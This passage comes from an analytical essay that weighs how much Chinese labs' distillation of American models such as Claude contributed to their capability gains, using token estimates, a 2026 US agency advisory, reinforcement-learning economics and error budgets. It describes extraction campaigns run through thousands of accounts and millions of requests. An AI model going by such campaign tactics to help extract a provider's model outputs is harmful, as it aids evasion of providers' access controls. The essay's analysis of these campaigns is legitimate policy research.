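These are large amounts for fine-tuning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists two well-known open collections, Tülu 3 with about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3 with about 10 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. He therefore thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot traffic could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect. He thinks a small team was probably responsible for them, without much of the company knowing.

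All four amounts are small compared with pre-training. Even Alibaba's 288 billion tokens are less than 1% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4, so the follower had to get nearly all of its pre-training text elsewhere. The exchanges could still have been useful, because the students in the R1 experiment show that a small amount of text can have a large effect.

The detected traffic also saved the labs little chip time. Generating 288 billion tokens with DeepSeek's V3, at the speed assumed earlier for synthetic data, would take about 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on the cluster that trained V3. On these figures, the labs gained mainly the quality of Claude's answers, because they could have produced the same volume of text themselves. A lab that had to generate and discard many answers for each one it kept would have saved more chip time.

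The token estimates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because the labs probably didn't train on everything they collected. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which turns many tokens into a few good ones, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers. The estimates could be too low because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, not what the same labs obtained from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

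Outsiders have not verified the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, describes them as the provider's allegations and says they are lower bounds and cover different periods. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It also has a commercial interest in the dispute and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. However, MiniMax's total would have to be too high by a factor of 30 for the true figure to match the size of the text that DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students.

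Anthropic didn't give dates for DeepSeek's exchanges, so we can't tie them to a particular model. Just Security cites the February disclosures, along with a similar complaint from OpenAI, as proof that the efficiency people admired in R1 "did not rest on engineering alone". That conclusion about R1 needs evidence that DeepSeek collected the outputs before January 2025.

### The advisory of September 2026

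The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI is the most detailed official attempt to connect particular American models with particular Chinese ones. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The skills listed in the advisory include reasoning, software engineering, legal work and creative writing. The agencies also say that distillation shortened the companies' development times and lowered their training costs, but they don't estimate by how much.

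The agencies base their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The claim doesn't follow from scale alone. By the estimates above, four of the companies collected about 450 billion tokens from Claude, yet a single pre-training run now uses tens of trillions. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need to estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

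The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with its dates. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models", but DeepSeek had released both by January 20, 2025.

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, as OpenAI used slightly different names | Possibly the first |
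| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least eight of the 12 models came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. That would make most of the list possible, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the agencies give.

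Some outside evidence supports the idea that DeepSeek changed teachers in 2025. Epoch AI describes an analysis of the words and phrases each model overuses, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's output to Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence. Models can also resemble one another because they train on the same web pages, many of which now contain text written by AI.

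The advisory's list omits OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 nearly matched. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning. If the agencies had evidence for that, the advisory was the obvious place to mention it. The listed models that existed in time could have given DeepSeek good ordinary answers, but they were not reasoning models, so they could not have supplied the long chains of reasoning that made R1 different from V3. The advisory therefore adds little to the case that distillation explains V3 and R1, the two models that started the argument.

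The dates fit the claim about Kimi K3 better, but only for the last part of training. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot launched K3 in July, so Moonshot had less than two months to collect the answers and train on them. That is long enough for fine-tuning, but probably too short for Fable 5 to have shaped much of the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Pre-training accounts for most of the FLOP in K3's estimate. Moonshot could have used older Claude and GPT models for longer, since the agencies say its campaign began in mid-2025.

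The Chinese government's replies don't address these details. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry calls distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and says some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This argument is mainly about whether distillation is legitimate, and it would hold even if every count were correct. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

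AsiaOne reports that American officials raised distillation privately at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended it as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with the talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither they nor the official estimated how much of the narrowing came from distillation.

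### Gains from reinforcement learning

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model has to learn from its own answers rather than another model's, because the training has to correct the choices it actually makes. Lambert notes in Interconnects that generating these answers takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. A follower has to supply that compute itself, however much text it has collected from Claude.

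*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centrepiece of post-training in 2025. Interconnects lists the post-training stages for two later Chinese models. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text, then used reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks together. Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5, then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic work and general ability. Answers copied from another model would mostly enter during fine-tuning. But these lists don't measure how much each stage improved the model, so they can't show that the copied answers were unimportant.

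Many of these recipes include a step called distillation, but the word's frequent appearance in Chinese technical reports is not evidence of copying from American companies. DeepSeek merged V4's specialist models by "on-policy distillation", which replaced a stage of reinforcement learning, according to a passage of its report quoted by VESSL AI. Other developers also combine specialists this way, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). In this method, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. Closed American models don't expose those probabilities, so a lab generally needs a teacher whose weights it has.

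DeepSeek has also shown that reinforcement learning can work without a teacher's examples. It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from about 16% to over 70%, compared with 79.8% for R1, which was trained on such examples first. R1-Zero's answers were harder to read and sometimes mixed languages. The experiment doesn't completely rule out a teacher's influence, because V3's pre-training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

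A teacher can still make reinforcement learning much cheaper at the start. If every answer to a question is wrong, the model learns almost nothing from it. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 16 answers to each question, and the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

Here p is the model's chance of success on a single attempt. If p is 0.1%, 1.6% of questions produce at least one correct answer. If a few thousand worked examples raise p to 5%, 56% do, so the same number of attempts yields about 35 times as many useful questions. A lab without a teacher could start with easier questions or fine-tune the model on its own rare successes, but both would take more compute or time. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce most of a model's gains even if distilled text determines how quickly they begin.

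American models can also contribute to reinforcement learning without providing text to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and that labs use such access to generate tens of thousands of new tasks. Good grading is valuable for subjects such as writing, where a program can't check the answer. But even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 reported exchanges as grades, they would have covered only 293 of the 10,400 steps in a run like R1-Zero's. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude's grades live during a training run, given how scattered the access was. New tasks could matter more, because a lab can use each one many times.

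The objection is strongest for skills that followers already have. As a follower's own success rate rises, each answer saves it less compute. In the example at the start, the saving fell from 22-fold to 1.7-fold. Answers probably save followers little in mathematics now, and Lambert says there are plenty of models to learn it from. This was not yet true of agentic work in February 2026, when he judged Claude Opus 4.6 better at it than any rival. The labs' behaviour suggests they agreed. All three campaigns that Anthropic described that month targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, and when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

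## Whether the residual can be divided between causes

Better methods and distillation each seem sufficient to explain how the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute made up its 3.9-fold disadvantage. If methods improve tenfold a year, seven months of progress would make up all of it. If distillation saves 3 to 6 times the compute, it would make up most or all of it. The follower may have benefited from both, but then one of the estimates is too high or something else held the follower back. The disadvantage is the same size in every case, so its size can't be used to tell these possibilities apart.

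### One number and several unknowns

Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several different sets of causes would produce the same data. The residual is roughly a product of its possible causes:

residual ≈ hidden compute × inflated scores × better methods × borrowed ideas × distillation × chance

Each cause's factor is a multiple of compute, and a factor of 1 means the cause made no difference. A residual of 8 could come from a factor of 2 each for hidden compute, methods and distillation. It could also come from distillation alone, or from methods worth a factor of 16 combined with bad luck that halved the gain.

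A residual of 1 doesn't rule out copying, because the factors that make it up can be less than 1. A lab with poor methods might have used a rival's answers to bring its model up to the capability expected for its compute.

Testing the model on more benchmarks gives only limited help in separating the causes. Each benchmark adds an equation, but it also adds unknowns, because the causes affect different tests differently. Training on R1's answers, for example, raised GPQA scores as much as several times more compute would have, and MATH scores as much as orders of magnitude more. To divide the residual, an analyst has to measure some of the causes separately. DeepSeek's published weights make this possible for hidden compute in V3's final run, and they rule out a very large amount. There is no similar check on the other causes.

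### Distillation inside the efficiency estimates

We can't estimate distillation's contribution by subtracting published estimates of ordinary efficiency gains and seeing what remains, because those estimates already include distillation.

Catch-up rates are calculated from the model that reached each score with the least training compute, and distillation is a common way to train a model with less compute. For example, Scher compared two Alibaba models and got a rate of about 40 times a year. Alibaba trained the newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly on the output of its own larger Qwen3 models, and used older Qwen models to write some of the pre-training text. The compute total for Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't include the compute used for those other models.

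The regression by Mertens and colleagues has the same problem because they explicitly count teacher models as part of a developer's efficiency. The two most efficient developers in their data are Nvidia and Microsoft, each at about 60 times the baseline. Both used larger models to help make small ones, and Microsoft has said that its earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4.

Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. The first model to pass that score, Google's Flan-UL2, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Mertens and colleagues attribute this reduction about equally to shared progress and to the companies' own techniques.

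But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down an existing 15-billion-parameter model, then retraining the smaller version with the original as its teacher. The compute in the regression matches the retraining alone, which used 94 billion tokens. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Including that compute would turn the 50-fold reduction into a nearly sixfold increase. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student would be unfair, because Nvidia could use the teacher for other things, but leaving it out makes the gains from distillation look like pure efficiency gains.

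Correcting for progress with such an estimate also removes some of the distillation the analyst is trying to find. Suppose the measured rate of progress is 10 times a year, but would be 5 times without distilled models. Over seven months, the analyst divides the follower's 3.9-fold disadvantage by 3.8, gets 1.0 and concludes that nothing is left for distillation to explain. The correct divisor is 2.6, which leaves a residual of 1.5.

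Subtracting distillation first causes the opposite error. The sixfold saving in Olmo 3's training tokens came from a whole recipe, of which distillation was one part. An analyst who divided 3.9 by 6 would have nothing left to attribute to better methods. Whichever cause the analyst subtracts first gets credit that belongs partly to the other.

### Causes that change each other's effects

Even accurate estimates of each cause's effect might not multiply to give the combined effect. In Dwarkesh Patel and Han's experiments with public recipes, newer data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold, newer recipes alone cut it 3.7-fold, and both together cut it about 15-fold. The newer recipes therefore cut compute by only about 1.25-fold when used with the newer data.

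The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit in such cases. It averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Mertens and colleagues use it to divide the variation in scores between compute, date and developer. For Patel and Han's result, averaging on a logarithmic scale would attribute a factor of about 7 to data and about 2.1 to recipes. The split is reasonable, but it is a convention, and calculating it requires knowing what each cause does alone. To calculate it for Kimi K3, outsiders would need a version trained without any American model's output, and no such version is public.

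Distillation and good methods can reinforce each other. For example, the largest Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept far more of R1's ability on GPQA than the smallest one did. A lab that can train a strong base model may therefore gain more from the same stolen text than a weaker lab. Dividing that extra gain between the text and the base model makes little sense.

The causes can also replace each other. A lab without a teacher model can train its model on its own best answers, which *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes as workable but somewhat wasteful of compute. The paper also argues that getting a model to its first few correct answers rarely limits reinforcement learning. The harder problems include building a wide enough variety of training environments and dealing with errors in the programs that check answers.

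If the causes are substitutes, distillation's contribution can reasonably be measured in two ways. Suppose that training on a teacher's text is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3, and that training on text the lab generated itself would have been equivalent to multiplying it by 2. Compared with using neither, the teacher's text contributed a factor of 3. But if the lab lost access to the teacher, it could use its own text instead, so its effective compute would fall by a factor of only 1.5. The first number is useful for describing how the model was made, and the second for predicting the effect of a ban on distillation.

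### An error budget for R1 and o1

Before dividing a gap between causes, we should check that it is larger than the errors in measuring it. Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 give a tenfold gap with four main sources of error.

| Source of error | Factor either way | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| R1's compute | 1.3 | 1% |
| o1's compute | 3 | 15% |
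| Ordinary variation in R1's efficiency | 6.4 | 42% |
| Ordinary variation in o1's efficiency | 6.4 | 42% |

The factor for R1's compute roughly covers the differences between counting methods. The factor of 3 for o1's compute is a judgement, and the factor of 6.4 comes from the 41-fold spread between efficient and inefficient models in the regression. Each factor should cover the middle 80% of cases. For example, R1's true compute should have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate.

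If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their squared logarithms add:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 6.4)² + (ln 6.4)²)) ≈ 17

The 80% band runs from 0.6 (10 ÷ 17) to 170 (10 × 17). It includes 1, the value at which DeepSeek would have no systematic advantage over OpenAI. If the two companies were equally efficient on average, about 15% of such comparisons would still show a gap of tenfold or more in R1's favour.

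If OpenAI published o1's exact compute and R1's were also known exactly, the band would shrink only from 17 to 14, because most of the uncertainty comes from how much individual models vary.

The result therefore depends on the factor of 6.4 for each model's ordinary variation, which is the most questionable assumption. It comes from models that don't reason before answering, whereas R1 and o1 do. Developers may also take more care over an expensive flagship than over the many small models in the regression, which would make the true variation smaller. Some of the measured spread is probably error in the compute estimates, and the budget counts that error again in its first two rows. If ordinary variation were only a factor of 3 for each model, the combined band would be a factor of about 7, and the tenfold gap would be outside it. At a factor of about 4.1, the band would equal the gap.

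The variation could also be larger than assumed. Much of the excitement about R1 was about mathematics, and the spread on MATH Level 5 was 186-fold. Using that figure widens the band to a factor of 48.

It is also doubtful that the errors for R1 and o1 are independent. If a benchmark favours reasoning models in general, both models share that error, and it largely cancels in the gap between them. "Ordinary variation" also includes the effects of each model's fine-tuning, and some models in the regression learned from teachers. A gap within the band is no larger than gaps that often occur between models, but distillation may have helped cause those gaps too.

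The comparison also does not account for dates. Allowing for seven months of progress at 10 times a year would reduce the gap to a factor of 2.6. However, that rate is uncertain by a factor of 5 either way, which over seven months is also a factor of 2.6 and widens the combined uncertainty band from 17 to about 20.

Comparing R1 with a fitted scaling line is more informative than comparing it with one rival. The line averages over many models, so o1's unknown compute and its individual peculiarities drop out. Only R1's compute and R1's own variation remain:

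combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 6.4)²)) ≈ 6.5

A tenfold residual against the line would be outside this band, and about one model in 17 would reach it by chance. That is weak evidence about a model people singled out for doing well, because in a year with a dozen notable releases there would be about an even chance that at least one was that far above the line. The calculation also treats the line as exact and needs one fitted to reasoning models of R1's date, which the regression does not provide.

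### The same arithmetic for Kimi K3

Kimi K3's compute is less certain than R1's. The estimates were 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for K3 and perhaps 10²⁶–10²⁷ for the leading American models. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale differ by a factor of about 18.

K3 did not quite match those models. SCSP gives ECI scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5. Raschka's method puts K3 about 84 days behind the American frontier when it launched. If the frontier's training compute grows 5 times a year and methods improve 10 times, the ordinary advantage of arriving 84 days later is:

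(5 × 10)^(84/365) ≈ 2.5

Dividing 18 by 2.5 gives a residual of about 7. But on private benchmarks, open models have generally been eight to ten months behind. If K3's true lag was nine months, ordinary progress accounts for a factor of about 19, which leaves no residual.

| Leaders' compute relative to K3's | Residual if K3 was 84 days behind | Residual if K3 was nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
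| 3 times (lowest estimate) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 times (the national ratio) | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 18 times (middle estimate) | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 times (highest estimate) | 41 | 5.3 |

The second row uses a ratio from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which puts US AI compute at about nine times China's. That ratio compares countries, and the ratio between Anthropic's and Moonshot's final training runs may be different.

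Treating the two compute ranges as 80% bands adds uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 for K3 and 3.2 for its rivals. Combined with the same ordinary variation as before, the total uncertainty is a factor of about 19. Even the residual of 7 then has a band from 0.4 to about 140, and a residual of 7 or more would arise by chance in about one comparison in five.

K3's figures are therefore compatible with distillation worth 7 times the compute, with distillation worth 3 times and better methods making up the rest, or with no distillation. Launch dates do limit how much K3 could have been trained on the answers of particular models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3, which left time for some fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers. K3 launched only 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, which left almost no time to do the same with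 that model.

### The positions on attribution

The evidence that Chinese labs distill American models is much stronger than the evidence of what they gain from it. Toner (2026), a policy researcher testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, found the evidence of extraction strong. The most detailed evidence is Anthropic's February report, which described over 24,000 accounts. Such account records can show what a lab collected without showing how much its models improved.

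Several people have asked for an estimate of that improvement. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions on AI models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has complained that people rarely support their views on the question with numbers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese labs' strategy. This could mean that the labs devote much of their effort to it, which the number and sophistication of the campaigns would support. It could also mean that most of the models' capability comes from distillation, but showing that would require evidence about the models. Jamestown Foundation is close to the second reading when it calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models.

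The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write, analyze and refine its own software. This could have saved its engineers months of work without adding any tokens to a training set, so a count of copied text would not capture it.

Epoch AI comes closest to giving a number. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. If "several" means 3 to 6, distillation covers between about half and three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. But Epoch AI's tenfold gap refers mainly to labs' overall compute budgets, so it isn't the same as the gap between R1 and o1.

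SCSP wants the United States to act against distillation, but it warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains. In the history it charts, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during it. These dates don't fit a simple account in which the campaigns closed the gap, though Chinese labs may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns.

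Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial and emphasizes other causes. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) separates the size of the gap from the question of whether distillation explains it, a question on which Denain's estimates of research spending also bear. In later essays listed with *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert says the best open models are trained slightly too much for benchmarks and cover a narrower range of skills. He thinks many recent gains come from reinforcement learning environments that resemble the tests, and that some labs may depend on buying such data. Purchased environments could raise a score without a better architecture or any copied answers, but most breakdowns of the residual don't include them.

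Those essays also quote Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who says that Moonshot is probably as skilled as the American labs and that it mainly lacks compute. He notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have regularly fallen behind Chinese labs despite spending more. If so, skill varies enough between American companies to outweigh large differences in spending, and an analyst who assumes that all leaders are equally competent will misjudge how much of a follower's capability is unexplained.

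tilmanr and Schaeffer ask a different question, which is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. That is why they divide Chinese capability into homegrown and US-derived parts, and why smuggled chips belong with distillation in the second part. In the compute arithmetic, smuggled chips belong elsewhere, because they raise the follower's compute and shrink the residual. A model trained efficiently on smuggled Blackwells could have a residual of 1 and still be heavily US-derived. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, fits the arithmetic better. It puts smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips in one group, and treats espionage and distillation separately.

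Even within the US-derived part, a slowdown would affect the causes differently. Smuggled chips would keep working at full speed, but distilling from a teacher model that had stopped improving would soon add little. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think it may matter a great deal and partly because they think it is fixable. Its being fixable would be a good reason to act even if distillation's share were uncertain, provided the measures were cheap.

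### Claims that compute figures can test

Compute figures are useful for testing claims about compute, such as whether a reported training run is physically plausible or whether a lab could have hidden ten times as much pre-training in a model whose weights are public. Analysts can also use them to test a claim that a follower could not have achieved its results without outside help, by checking whether other developers have done as well with the same compute.

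Compute estimates and scaling laws give a weaker check on claims about how much distillation reduced the compute needed. If someone says that distillation cut Moonshot's compute needs by a factor of 20, and the whole residual is a factor of 4, then other causes must have raised those needs by a factor of 5. That may be true, but the person making the claim should say what those causes were.

This method can't show whether distillation is the core of a lab's strategy, or how much of one model's capability came from a rival's text. A lab could measure that share directly by training the same base model with and without the text. Outsiders can only compare groups of models and hope that the other causes average out.

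One such comparison would be between accused and unaccused labs. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author had visited most of China's leading labs, objects to the claim that the whole country distills when Anthropic had accused only three companies. If distillation matters a lot, the accused companies should have larger residuals than the rest. But given the spread of 6.4 either way, an analyst who knew compute exactly would still need about 28 independent models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold effect at the 5% significance level. Models from the same company share staff, data and methods, so they aren't independent. The agencies have since named six companies, which leaves few major Chinese labs for the other group, and some of those may distill undetected.

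A comparison over time would avoid some of these problems, because each lab would serve as its own control. If American companies succeeded in blocking distillation, the next models from labs that relied on it should have smaller residuals. Lambert's December 2026 podcast links to Anthropic's "Distillation defenses" from October, OpenAI's "Combatting adversarial distillation" from November, and a late-November ChinaTalk article predicting that an American rule on remote access to chips will slow China's AI. If the new defenses and the chip rule take effect at about the same time, a slowdown in Chinese models during 2027 would be hard to attribute to either one. Better estimates of how much compute the labs lost would help separate the two effects, because losing chips should reduce a lab's compute, while losing access to teacher models should reduce what its models achieve with the compute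 that remains.
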